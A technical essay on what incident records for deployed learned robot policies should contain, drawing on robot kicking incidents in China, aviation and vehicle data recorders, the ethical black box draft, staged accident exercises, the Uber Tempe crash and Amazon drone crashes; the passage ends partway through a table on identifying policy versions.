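# What Incident Records for Deployed Learned Robot Policies Should Contain

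## Learned robot policies and the questions an investigator asks

A learned robot policy is a trained model that turns what a robot senses, and any instructions it receives, into movement commands. Engineers increasingly use these models in machines that work near people. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from an automotive engineering congress, lists warehouses, factories, healthcare and public spaces among the settings. When one of these machines injures somebody or breaks something, an investigator has to find out what it did, what software was controlling it and who allowed it to operate there. The investigator can work only from the incident record, which is the set of preserved facts from which a person can reconstruct an accident or a near miss.

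### The kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a humanoid robot in a blue wig gave a martial-arts show at the Urumqi Botanical Garden Amusement Park in Xinjiang. Sing Tao Headline's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026) describes footage of the robot punching the air, moving forward, spinning round and kicking a boy of about six in the abdomen. The boy doubled up in pain, but his mother later said he was not seriously hurt. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, a public catalogue entry built from press reports, identifies the robot only as "likely" a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and treats the cause of the kick as not established.

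Much of the foreign coverage shared the video with social media comments. The more useful reports relay the Chinese newspaper Dahe Daily, which quoted the boy's family and telephoned the park. They matter most for establishing who controlled the robot, because several outlets say that a person was operating it. 自由時報's *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026), from Taiwan's Liberty Times, states this as fact and names the park's manager as the operator. In *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任*, the Hong Kong journalist 林 attributes the same claim to the boy's parent. The parent also said that another visitor had to supply the evidence, and that the park would probably have denied the kick without it. According to Sing Tao Headline, someone hung up when Dahe Daily rang the park on 3 June. The city bureau that manages the park gave no answer either. The park posted videos of the robot wearing a sign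 that blamed its kung-fu master.

The only public evidence about who controlled the robot is therefore one parent's statement, which may well be right. Even if it is, "operating" does not specify how the person controlled the robot. The manager of another amusement park told the magazine China News Weekly that a complete novice can easily learn to run a show robot from a handset (中国新闻周刊, *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, 2026). A handset can steer a robot step by step or start a stored routine that the robot performs by itself. If the robot was being steered, a person chose the kick at that moment, but if it was running a stored routine, someone chose the kick days or months earlier, with no particular child in mind.

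Reports disagree even about what the video shows. Sing Tao Headline reports that the robot stopped at once and backed away. *Βίντεο*, an article on the Greek site Enikos that relays the New York Post, says the robot lost its balance, took a few steps back and then carried on with the show. The difference matters to an investigator because a halt might mean that a person or a safety function intervened, while a resumed routine might mean that nothing in the machine detected the contact.

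The video establishes a movement, a contact and the lack of a barrier. It does not show what software was running, and the robot's name does not settle that, because different owners run different programs on the G1. It also does not show who or what was in control, who had allowed a robot to throw kicks within reach of a crowd of children, or whether anyone had considered the matter. An earlier case shows how little a video of a kick reveals about its cause. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor and so a weak source for detail, describes a G1 that kicked an engineer while it was copying a human's movements. A kick of that kind starts with the person the robot is imitating, so the remedy would have little in common with the remedy for a badly chosen stored routine.

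### What a learned policy is

Boston Dynamics' *large behavior models atlas find new footing* describes a learned robot policy. The policy takes in camera images, proprioception (the robot's sense of its own joint positions and motion) and a written prompt, and outputs actions for the whole body of the company's Atlas humanoid 30 times a second. It learned those actions from examples rather than from rules someone wrote. Training adjusted the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, until its output resembled the examples.

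A policy that combines sight, language and movement in this way is a vision-language-action model. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes two essential parts: a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture, and a mechanism that converts its output into movements. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as treating control like text prediction, with the next token representing a bit of movement instead of a bit of a word. Other models, including the Atlas policy, convert the output by flow matching, which refines random noise into a stretch of motion, so the same scene can produce somewhat different movements on two runs unless someone has fixed the source of the randomness.

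Such models usually plan a little way ahead. The policy in *HAF-VLA* (2026), a design for humanoids, predicts a chunk of 100 actions. Each action is a list of 32 numbers, of which 26 control the body and six are padding. A robot that executes part of a chunk before looking again is acting on an older view of the world, and may not account for a child who has stepped forward during a spin.

### The robot control stack

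The policy is one layer among several. Designers draw the boundaries in different places, but an investigator can expect to meet most of these:

| Layer | What it does | What it might contribute to a kick |
|---|---|---|
| Task planner | Breaks a goal into steps | Selects a spin kick as the next move |
| Learned policy | Turns images, body sensing and the current step into intended movement | Sets the path of the leg |
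| Motion controller | Turns intended movement into joint commands and keeps the robot upright | Shifts the swing to save the robot's balance |
| Safety controller | Checks commands against limits, and blocks or stops them | Lets the kick through |
| Remote operator | Starts, steers, advises or stops the robot from a distance | Orders the kick, or fails to stop it |

In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, the planner is a small language model that splits an instruction into simpler ones, and the policy below it produces eight steps of movement for each. These simpler instructions are sentences, so a person can read them in a log. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes LeVERB, in which the upper model instead outputs "verbs" that are strings of numbers. The controller is trained to act on them,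 but a person can't read them. In *Helix*, from the humanoid maker Figure, a model for scene and language runs seven to nine times a second, and a faster policy turns its output into motion. A log recorded at the slower model's rate would miss most of what the faster policy did.

A motion controller, which may itself be a learned model, converts the intended movement into an actual one. *HWAM* (2026) describes a humanoid in which the upper policy proposes a trajectory and a whole-body controller adapts it to the forces on the robot at that instant. The body's response differs from the proposal enough that the upper policy has to learn to allow for it. Different parts of the body may also use different controllers. *HAF-VLA* sends walking and waist commands through controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score), but sends arm, hand and head commands to ordinary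 position control. In that design, an investigator would examine different software after a wild swing of the arm than after a wild swing of the leg.

A safety controller checks a policy's proposed actions because the policy is poor at checking them itself. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) argues that vision-language-action models trained by imitation cannot represent what an action will lead to and have no way to decline to act. It therefore treats the policy's output as a suggestion and uses a separate shield to check it. The argument applies to the policies it describes, but designers can add prediction or a refusal option to later ones. An incident record should include both the action the policy proposed and the action the shield permitted. If it includes only the permitted action, investigators cannot tell whether the shield failed or never received a proposal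 that looked unsafe.

The remote operator can intervene at almost any layer. In teleoperation, a distant person commands the motion directly. In remote assistance, that person answers a question or offers guidance while the robot keeps moving itself, as with some driverless cars. Software still shapes the motion even under direct command. Boston Dynamics, for example, collects training data through a virtual-reality headset that works with a predictive motion controller, so software reworks the operator's gestures before they reach the joints. Saying that a human was controlling the robot therefore never fully explains why it moved as it did.

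### Why the source code does not explain the behaviour

In a conventional program, an investigator might find a line that forbids a kick when someone stands within two metres, or find that there is none. A learned policy also has code, but most of it loads the weights and does arithmetic with them, so the same code with different weights makes the robot behave differently. The weights are a very long list of numbers, and no single number represents a rule such as "keep away from children".

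*Introducing Helix 02* reports that, by Figure's own count, one learned whole-body controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The controller was trained on over 1,000 hours of human motion data and on simulation. Figure reasonably presents this as an achievement, but it also leaves an engineer with 109,504 fewer lines to read after a fall. Li and colleagues argue that end-to-end models, which run from sensor to action without separate stages, need more testing after development because they are harder to interpret. The weights alone also do not determine a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on simulated high-definition images will fail if the real camera has a resolution of 800 by 600.

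Source code still matters because speed limits, emergency stops and the software that passes messages between layers are often conventional programs, and a fault in them can hurt someone just as badly. But to investigate the learned part, an investigator has to run the exact model, with the same settings, on what the robot sensed and see what it outputs. This is possible only if someone kept the model, the settings and the sensor data.

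### Logs, records, trails and reports

People use several terms loosely for records of a robot's behavior. A raw log is the data that a robot's software writes as it runs, such as joint angles, error messages and camera frames. Programmers usually design it for debugging, and a robot short of storage may overwrite it within hours. The "ethical black box", a proposed flight recorder for robots, would draw on this data.

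The incident record keeps only what bears on the event, but it also includes things that no sensor produces, such as the floor plan, the hire contract and a bystander's video. An audit trail lists in chronological order who changed, approved or commanded what. It would show that a technician installed a new model on Tuesday and that a supervisor signed for it, but not how the robot's leg moved. A report to a regulator comes later, follows the regulator's form and deadline, and contains conclusions. Readers can check those conclusions only against the other three records, so a company that files the report but lets the logs lapse has kept the record that is hardest to test.

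An accident is an unintended event in which the robot injures a person or damages property. A near miss is an unintended event that did neither but easily could have. Regulators may also set a severity threshold, so a bruise might not count. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* describes a probable near miss at a school sports day in Xinjiang, a month before the Urumqi show. A robot tripped, fell and began throwing kicks towards the performers, who stepped back. If no kick landed, the only difference from an accident was where people happened to be standing. The robot's data provide the same evidence in both cases, which is a good reason to preserve them in both. NDTV adds that too many people had confused the robot, but footage of the fall cannot show what caused it.

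### Permission, cause and liability

On 12 November 2025, a robot at the science museum in the city of Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten visit. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to 中国新闻周刊.

Causation concerns why the robot's foot hit the girl's face. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made an error at the controls. Authorisation concerns who had permitted the robot to do what it was doing there and then. *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (羊城晚报 [Yangcheng Evening News], 2026) reported that, according to local officials, staff were still testing the act and had not yet opened it to the public. This raises the question of who let a rehearsal with kicks go ahead while a kindergarten class was within range. The family asked repeatedly for the operator's qualifications and training records and received none. Legal liability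 concerns who must pay compensation or face other legal consequences. The parties settled privately, so compensation could be paid without anyone proving the cause or showing who had given permission.

Whether a robot was authorised to act, whether it caused the harm, and who is liable are separate questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others. A fully authorised robot can cause an injury, and an unauthorised one can be present at an injury it did not cause. A court may hold a company liable for an employee's mistake even when the company had expressly forbidden what the employee did. Perlo and colleagues expect highly autonomous machines to strain liability law further, and give the example of a robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ. An incident record can hold the facts about permission and cause that a court would need to decide such a case.

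### The five questions

Those facts answer five questions.

1. **What happened?** This covers what the robot sensed, what each layer proposed, what command reached the joints and what the body did. In February 2026, 中国新闻周刊 reports, a humanoid in a Chengdu shopping plaza left its preset path and knocked down an elderly spectator. To confirm even that short sentence an investigator needs both the preset path and the path the robot took.

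2. **Which policy was running?** The answer has to identify the weights and everything else that shaped the output, including changes made after the sale. Museums often buy Unitree robots and have them reprogrammed for shows. When reporters asked the company that ran the Xiangyang show whether it had modified the robot, it replied only that it provided operating services, according to 羊城晚报.

3. **In what context did it act?** A kick that is harmless on a fenced stage is dangerous on an open floor. The robot's body, the site, the task, the operating mode and the people nearby all belong here.

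4. **On whose authority?** Somebody may have approved the policy for release, somebody else its use at the site, and a third person may have been holding the handset. The handset shows who could command the robot at that moment, and the approvals show what that person had permission to do with it.

5. **In what update or rollback state?** A new version may have been installing, on trial, or on its way out after a fault, with the earlier version due to return. Two robots of the same model on the same stage can differ in this respect if an update has reached one and not the other, and a fleet-wide version number would then be wrong for one of them.

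## What existing recorders capture and what they leave out

Engineers have had the most practice with the first of the five questions, what happened. Airliners carry flight recorders, most new cars carry a small crash recorder, and in 2022 a group of British researchers drafted a standard for a similar recorder for robots. Each device produces some version of an action trace, a time-stamped record of what a machine sensed and decided, what commands it received and what it did. These devices leave gaps in the answer to the first question and cover the other four unevenly.

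### What an action trace proves

An investigator learns most from a trace by comparing its parts. Suppose a humanoid's knee swung to 60 degrees during a kick. If the command sent to the motor was only 20 degrees, the likely cause is the motor itself or somebody pushing the leg. If the command was 60 degrees but the policy's output was 20, a controller between the policy and the motor changed the movement. If the policy's output was 60, the investigator has to examine the policy and its inputs, such as a camera image or a signal from a handset.

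The time at which a value was recorded matters as much as the value itself. A robot whose camera had a child in view for two seconds before the kick has a different fault from one whose camera was pointing away. In the Urumqi case, a log of handset signals would be strong evidence of whether a person chose the kick at that moment.

A trace does not show why a learned policy turned a given image into a given movement, or whether anyone had allowed that movement. Finding out why requires rerunning the model. A trace can also miss the movement if the recorder samples too slowly. The Atlas policy described earlier issues 30 actions a second, so a recorder that writes once every two seconds would keep one action in 60, and a whole kick could happen between two entries.

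### Recorders in aircraft and cars

A flight data recorder runs without a trigger. US rules require airlines to run it from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll and to keep at least 25 hours of data. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) dates the recorder's introduction on larger aircraft to 1958. Early recorders stored navigation data, the positions of the control surfaces and how the pilots moved the controls. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including the headings, speeds and altitudes that the crew selected on the autopilot. Those selections are the closest cockpit equivalent to the prompt that a learned policy receives.

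A flight recorder does not hold the mechanic's sign-off or the pilot's licence, but other people keep those records. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes how air accident investigators combine recorder data with company documents and interviews with pilots and maintenance engineers. A hired show robot may have very little paperwork, or none that its operator will share, as in Xiangyang. Fitting robots with flight recorders would therefore reproduce only part of what makes air accident investigation work.

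A car's event data recorder keeps a few seconds of data from around a crash. In the United States, Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations specifies what the recorder must store if the manufacturer fits one. The original 2006 rule required five seconds of pre-crash data, sampled twice a second. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that five seconds often missed the important manoeuvres before crashes at junctions or off the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, or 200 samples of each measurement instead of ten.

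A car built today can lawfully keep only five seconds, because the longer recording is not yet required. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the rule now in effect, requires it in a quarter of a manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles built from 1 September 2028, and in all of those built from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have another year.

The trigger is a bigger problem for anyone copying this design. Under Part 563, an event occurs when the car's speed changes sharply enough, or when an airbag or similar one-use restraint fires. The threshold for forward motion is a change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 40 km/h that hits a 70-kilogram pedestrian and carries them along loses only about 1.8 km/h. The car would have to be travelling at about 180 km/h for the collision alone to reach the threshold. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*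 (Chen and Hynd, 2025) also warns that collisions with pedestrians and cyclists may not trigger a recording. A robot recorder triggered only by a hard jolt could miss a kick to a child for the same reason.

Vehicle recorders can also be designed to omit basic facts. The website GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, summarises a proposed change to UN Regulation 160, the rule for event data recorders, in *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026). The proposed wording excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about any user, and the date and time of the event. These exclusions protect drivers' privacy, but an investigator with only the data file could not tell which car had crashed or on what day.

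### Recorders for automated driving

If a car can drive itself, an investigator also needs to know whether the software was in control. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed within a lane. According to the United Nations, it has been in force since 22 January 2021. It requires a separate data storage system for automated driving, which records a timestamped flag whenever the lane keeping system's status changes. The flags cover switching on and off, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and serious failures. The manufacturer must also make it possible to identify which software was installed at the time of each event, which Part 563 does not require.

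The flags are good evidence of whether a person or the system was driving, but they provide little information about how the car was driven. They might show that the system was on at 14:03 and detected a collision at 14:05, but not what the cameras captured or how hard the car braked.

The UN's newer rules, which its vehicle standards forum approved in June 2026, go further. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two versions, each under a different treaty. UN Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026) gave governments six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties do. The other version, Global Technical Regulation 26, depends on national governments to adopt it. NHTSA's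 *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it into law, but can give notice that it cannot.

Both versions have an annex on data storage, and GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises the guidance behind it. The storage system records time-stamped flags, including one for leaving the operational design domain, the conditions under which the driving system is meant to operate safely. It also records continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a triggering event such as a collision. By April 2026 the working group had agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). For a robot, images from the seven seconds after the trigger could show whether it stopped or carried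 on after hitting someone, which is the point in dispute in Urumqi.

| Recorder | What starts a recording | What it holds | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Nothing: it runs throughout the flight | Flight path, controls, autopilot selections, condition of systems | At least 25 hours under US airline rules |
| US event data recorder | A sharp change of speed, or a restraint firing | Speed, braking, throttle and similar data | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 between 2028 and 2031 |
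| Store under UN Regulation 157 | A change in the automated system's status | Flags with date and time, linked to a software version | Until new entries overwrite old ones |
| Store under the UN's 2026 rules | A change of status, or a triggering event | Flags, motion and sensor data, camera images | 7 seconds either side of the trigger for images |

Regulators disagree somewhat about what these stores are for. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group sees them mainly as a way to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, with liability as a possible secondary use. Chen and Hynd, who advised the British government on the data, give liability more weight. They note that in Great Britain, a flag showing that the system was driving would make the company behind it legally liable instead of the person on board. A company that builds such a recorder is collecting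 evidence that may be used against it, which is a good reason for regulators, not the company, to specify the contents.

### The ethical black box

Winfield and van Maris's draft is the closest thing to a flight recorder specification for robots. It covers social robots, meaning service robots designed to interact with people. The recorder can be software inside the robot's controller or a separate process connected over a network. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does.

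The recorder holds one metadata record about the robot, one record about the state of its own storage, and as many operational records as will fit.

| Record | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| All | Record size, date, time, checksum | Required |
| Metadata | Robot's name and manufacturer | Required |
| Metadata | Name and contact details of the responsible person | Required |
| Metadata | Name and version of the recorder itself | Required |
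| Metadata | Robot's version, serial number and operator | Optional |
| Storage | Number of records, next writing position, dates and times of the oldest and newest | Required |
| Operational | Time on the robot's own clock | Required |
| Operational | Position demanded of each motor, and actual position | Optional |
| Operational | Touch, infrared, line-following, gyroscope, accelerometer and temperature readings | Optional |
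| Operational | Battery level and Wi-Fi status | Optional |
| Operational | Sound clips and camera frames | Optional |
| Operational | Text commands to the robot, and its replies | Optional |
| Operational | Decision code, with a reason | Optional |
| Storage and operational | Fields that the manufacturer defines | Optional |

Parts of the draft are well thought out. It stores the robot's clock time alongside the recorder's, so an investigator can correct for a difference between them. It records the position demanded of a motor separately from the position the motor reached, so an investigator can make the comparison in the knee example. It also includes the robot's decision and the reason for it.

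But almost all of it is optional. An operational record that contained only times, a size and a checksum would meet the draft's requirements. Some flexibility is sensible because a robot without a camera cannot supply camera frames, but the draft could have closed most of the gap by making each field compulsory for robots that have the relevant part. The metadata requirements are harder to justify, since they include the recorder's version but not the robot's. Without a serial number, an investigator with two identical robots from the same park could not tell from the metadata which one had produced the file.

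Even a completed version field might not help much. The draft's example gives the version of NAO, a small humanoid robot, as "4", which looks like a model number. That would not identify the weights of a learned policy, let alone the prompts and settings used with it.

The single metadata record cannot correctly label data from both before and after an update. Suppose a robot hurts a visitor on Monday while running version 4, a technician installs version 5 on Tuesday, and an investigator opens the recorder on Wednesday. If the technician updated the metadata, the recorder now shows version 5 for Monday's data. The metadata record's date would show that somebody rewrote it on Tuesday, but its old contents would be gone. If the technician didn't update the metadata, Monday's data are still labeled correctly, but the data recorded since the update are labeled version 4.

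The recorder also overwrites its oldest operational data when its storage is full. This is normal practice, and Regulation 157 permits something similar. But if the robot goes back to work after an accident, new records may erase those of the accident, and the draft contains no instruction to freeze the data after one.

The checksum detects accidental damage to a record but not deliberate changes, because the draft specifies a non-cryptographic function and anyone who altered a record could calculate a matching checksum. The draft also specifies the checksum's length inconsistently, calling for a 64-bit function but giving the result eight hexadecimal characters, which hold only 32 bits.

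An example in the draft shows how easily a wrong timestamp could mislead someone. It lists a user's command to halt at 08:40:27.1. A command to run appears eight records later, between entries for 08:40:38 and 08:40:40, but has the same 08:40:27.1 timestamp, presumably because of a typing error. After a real accident, an investigator would have to work out whether the user told the robot to run 11 seconds after telling it to halt, or gave both commands at once.

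The draft has no standard field for an approval, an update in progress or a rollback. A manufacturer could record these events in the fields it defines itself, up to 99 of them. But an outside investigator would then depend on the manufacturer to explain those fields, and two manufacturers would probably record the same events differently.

By default, the draft records motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds and a camera frame every ten. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 14 metres between two frames. These rates may be tolerable for a small, slow wheeled robot in a laboratory, but not for a humanoid making fast movements such as kung fu.

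The researchers presented the draft standard for an Ethical Black Box as a starting point and asked for comments. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Alan Winfield called it incomplete and promised further versions. Two years later, the team's paper on a staged exoskeleton accident still cited the 2022 draft.

### Staged accidents

The same research project set out to test its recorder by staging accidents and having people investigate them. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) proposes a scenario in which a neighbour finds an 85-year-old woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot wanders about. An actor would play the woman. The people playing the neighbour and the paramedic would not know about the accident in advance, so that their testimony would be realistic. Investigators would then have one day to examine that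 testimony and the recorder's data.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise held in February 2024. A volunteer played a warehouse worker wearing a powered exoskeleton that strengthens the arms. In the story, the worker scuffles with his supervisor, who falls and hurts his back. The worker then ignores advice to take a break, keeps lifting boxes alone, and is knocked out when a box falls on his face. The recorder stored 12 values once a second: six from the muscle sensors and the decisions based on them, and six for the position, torque and temperature of the two elbows. Two investigators, who knew in advance only the type of robot, inspected the scene, interviewed the people involved and read the log.

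For the falling box, the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, because every value in the log dropped to zero. This was correct, as the organisers had planned the power cut. For the scuffle, they could not establish whether the worker had pushed his supervisor. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which suggested that he had not, but they had little confidence in that answer because an unplanned fault had stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle sensors. Even a complete log might not have answered the question, because the recorder measured elbow movement and the worker could have pushed with his shoulder.

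Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but later acknowledge that a row of zeros could equally mean that the recorder had failed. To tell the two apart, they recommend a heartbeat, a regular entry that means only that the robot is switched on and working. This simple, useful addition would work best if the recorder had its own power supply and logged the absence of the robot's heartbeat, since a recorder that shuts down with the robot leaves the same gap in the log whichever of them failed.

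The investigators also found the muscle-sensor and control data hard to understand and wanted a tool to plot or replay the log. They thought afterwards that they should have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions. They also saw a risk in reading it first, because a log is persuasive but incomplete. For example, they learned from witnesses, not the log, that the worker had decided to carry on without a supervisor.

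One small exercise cannot show how much a recorder helps, because no second team investigated the same accident without the log. Carl Macrae, who led the investigation, had also co-written earlier papers for the project. Still, the exercise shows that a trace can settle what happened in one event and be nearly useless for another on the same day, depending on which sensors were working.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

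On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report in 2019.

The car's data gave the Board a detailed account of the last few seconds. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going, so it kept losing the best evidence that she was walking steadily into the car's path. It did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

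The system then held off braking for another second. A trace can show that delay, but not whether it was a fault or a choice. Uber's engineers had deliberately built in the one-second pause, which they called action suppression, because they worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. Uber had also set the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's system was driving. To understand both settings, investigators needed Uber's explanation of how it had designed and configured the car.

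The facts about supervision came from still other sources. Video from inside the car showed the safety operator repeatedly looking down, and records from a streaming service showed that a programme had been playing on her phone. Company records and interviews showed that Uber had reduced its test-car crews from two people to one and rarely checked the videos to see whether operators were watching the road.

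These facts were central to the Board's findings. The Board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. An investigator with only a perfect action trace would have written a convincing report about object classification and missed most of these causes.

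### What fuller records would cost

Companies might object to the cost of fuller records, and a rough estimate shows that the strength of this objection depends heavily on which records they mean. Suppose a humanoid has one camera taking 30 frames a second, at 307,200 bytes a frame, the size used in an example in the ethical black box draft. It also has 30 joints, and it stores the demanded position, actual position and torque of each as four-byte numbers 100 times a second. For versions and approvals, an allowance of 20 entries an hour, at 1,000 bytes each, is generous, since in most hours nobody changes or approves anything.

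| One hour of data | Size |
|---|---|
| Camera, every frame stored separately | 33.2 gigabytes |
| Camera, compressed to video at 4 megabits a second | 1.8 gigabytes |
| Joint data | 130 megabytes |
| Version and approval entries | 20 kilobytes |

An hour of joint data takes about 6,500 times as much space as an hour of version and approval entries, and an hour of compressed video takes 90,000 times as much. A robot working eight hours a day would produce about 58 megabytes of these entries in a year, which is less space than half an hour of joint data takes. Different assumptions would change these numbers, but no reasonable ones would make the entries expensive to store. The weights are much larger, at perhaps 6 gigabytes for a model with three billion parameters, but the developer has to keep only one copy of each version for the whole fleet.

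The objection is more serious for video. A company could meet it by keeping images only around an event, as in the UN's new rules. Fourteen seconds of separate frames take up about 129 megabytes, roughly the same as an hour of joint data. But images would be kept only if the event set off the trigger, and a near miss like the one at the Xinjiang sports day might not. Joint data are small enough to keep continuously, since a month of eight-hour days would take up about 31 gigabytes.

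Storage is only part of the cost of recording for longer. In the dispute over Part 563, safety campaigners told NHTSA that the longer recording needed only minor software changes and a little more memory. The parts suppliers' association replied that the recorder also has to save its data after a crash cuts the power. That might require larger capacitors for backup power, then a new circuit board and housing, and perhaps new crash tests. NHTSA kept the 20-second requirement but gave the industry more time, and estimated that the delay would save between $35.5 million and $89.8 million.

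The suppliers' argument applies to data that a machine is still gathering when it is hit. This includes a robot's joint data, and protecting the last few seconds of them may well need extra hardware. But a technician or supervisor can create version and approval entries before the robot moves, which gives the recorder plenty of time to save them. The difficulty is getting each layer of software to report its version and a named person to decide what the robot may do. Extra storage won't help a park fill in the approval entry if it has never decided whether its robot may kick near children.

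## Which policy was running

Shortly before 10 a.m. on 16 December 2024, an Amazon delivery drone coming in to land at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, cut power to its propellers 217 feet above the ground and fell. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, attributes both crashes to faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The readings indicated that the drones had landed, so the software switched off the propellers.

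The National Transportation Safety Board's probable cause, as copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, was an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update" that led to a loss of power in flight. Accounts of the weather conflict. Claims Journal reports that the update had made the sensors more easily confused by rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the Board's final report found no rain in the area that day. DroneDJ (2025) reports that the update made the lidar more sensitive. All of these accounts link the crashes to the new software.

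The finding depended on the software version because an action trace alone could not have supported it. A trace of either flight would show a false altitude followed by a shutdown, and a broken sensor could produce the same trace. To blame the update, an investigator also has to know that the drones were running it. None of these accounts suggests that the altitude software was a learned model, but an investigator of a learned policy also needs to know which version was running.

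The drone's hardware mattered too. Three people familiar with the programme told Bloomberg that Amazon's previous model also had two metal switches that closed when the drone touched the ground. One of them said the older drone registered a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed, so a false lidar reading would not have been enough while both switches were open. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it had found other ways to do the switches' job. If the account of the older drone is right, the same faulty update might have been harmless on it, so the software version alone would not have explained the crash.

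### Four ways to identify a policy

An investigator could identify a learned policy by its release name, a hash of its weights, a hash of its whole configuration, or its behaviour.

A release name, such as Helix 02, is a label chosen by the developer. It is easy to read, and investigators can use it to find the release notes and approvals. But a developer can change the software without changing the name, and the date of an accident is not enough to identify the version. A chronology published by NHTSA shows that the robotaxi company Zoox released updated software to one test fleet on 30 July 2024 and to its driverless fleet on 7 November. During the 100 days in between, an investigator would have needed to know which fleet a car belonged to in order to tell which software it was running.

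A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A forger could easily match the checksum in the ethical black box draft. If the hash in a robot's record matches the hash of a file in the developer's archive, the investigator can be practically certain of having the right weights.

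Nobody can recover the weights from a hash, however, so if the developer has deleted them, the hash shows only that the robot was running a model that no longer exists. Saving the same weights in a different file format also changes the hash without changing how the robot moves, so a mismatch is a reason to look further but does not prove that the robot behaved differently.

A hash of the weights also leaves out everything else that shapes the output. A hash of the policy configuration covers both the weights and these other parts. To make one, the developer's software lists the parts and hashes each.

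| Item in the list | What a change could do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Alter the learned behaviour |
| Standing prompt | Make the robot do a different task in the same scene |
| Camera and joint calibration | Put a hand or foot some distance from where the policy aimed |
| Scaling values that convert the model's output into joint angles | Make every movement larger or smaller |
| Sampling settings, such as the number of refinement steps | Make movements rougher or less predictable |
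| Motion and safety controllers | Reshape or block what the policy proposes |
| Software libraries and type of chip | Introduce small differences in the arithmetic |

If the items have hashes h₁ to hₙ, the configuration hash is

C = H(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

where H is the hash function. Two robots with the same C have the same list. If their values of C differ, the investigator can compare the two lists and may find that only the calibration has changed. The list has to be in the record for this to work, because C alone would reveal that something was different but not what. A user's spoken instructions and the policy's random numbers change too often to be in the list, so they belong in the action trace.

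A behavioural fingerprint identifies a policy without examining its files. A tester gives the policy a fixed set of inputs and compares its responses with earlier ones. This works even when the weights are secret, but it detects only the differences that the test inputs bring out. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, language models from different companies, gave identical answers to 24 test items. A robot policy gives the tester more to measure, but a test can still miss differences. If a replacement policy behaves differently in one scene in 100, a test of 24 randomly chosen scenes would miss the difference 79% of the time, and a tester would need 299 scenes for a 95% chance of catching it.

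In an incident record, "policy version" should therefore mean the configuration hash, the list it was computed from, and the times when the robot started and stopped using that configuration. The developer also has to keep the files. The release name is still worth recording as a label for people.

### Where each identifier fails

| Case | Release name | Hash of weights | Hash of configuration | Behavioural fingerprint |
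|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, new calibration or prompt | Same | Same | Changes | Changes only if a test input is sensitive to it |
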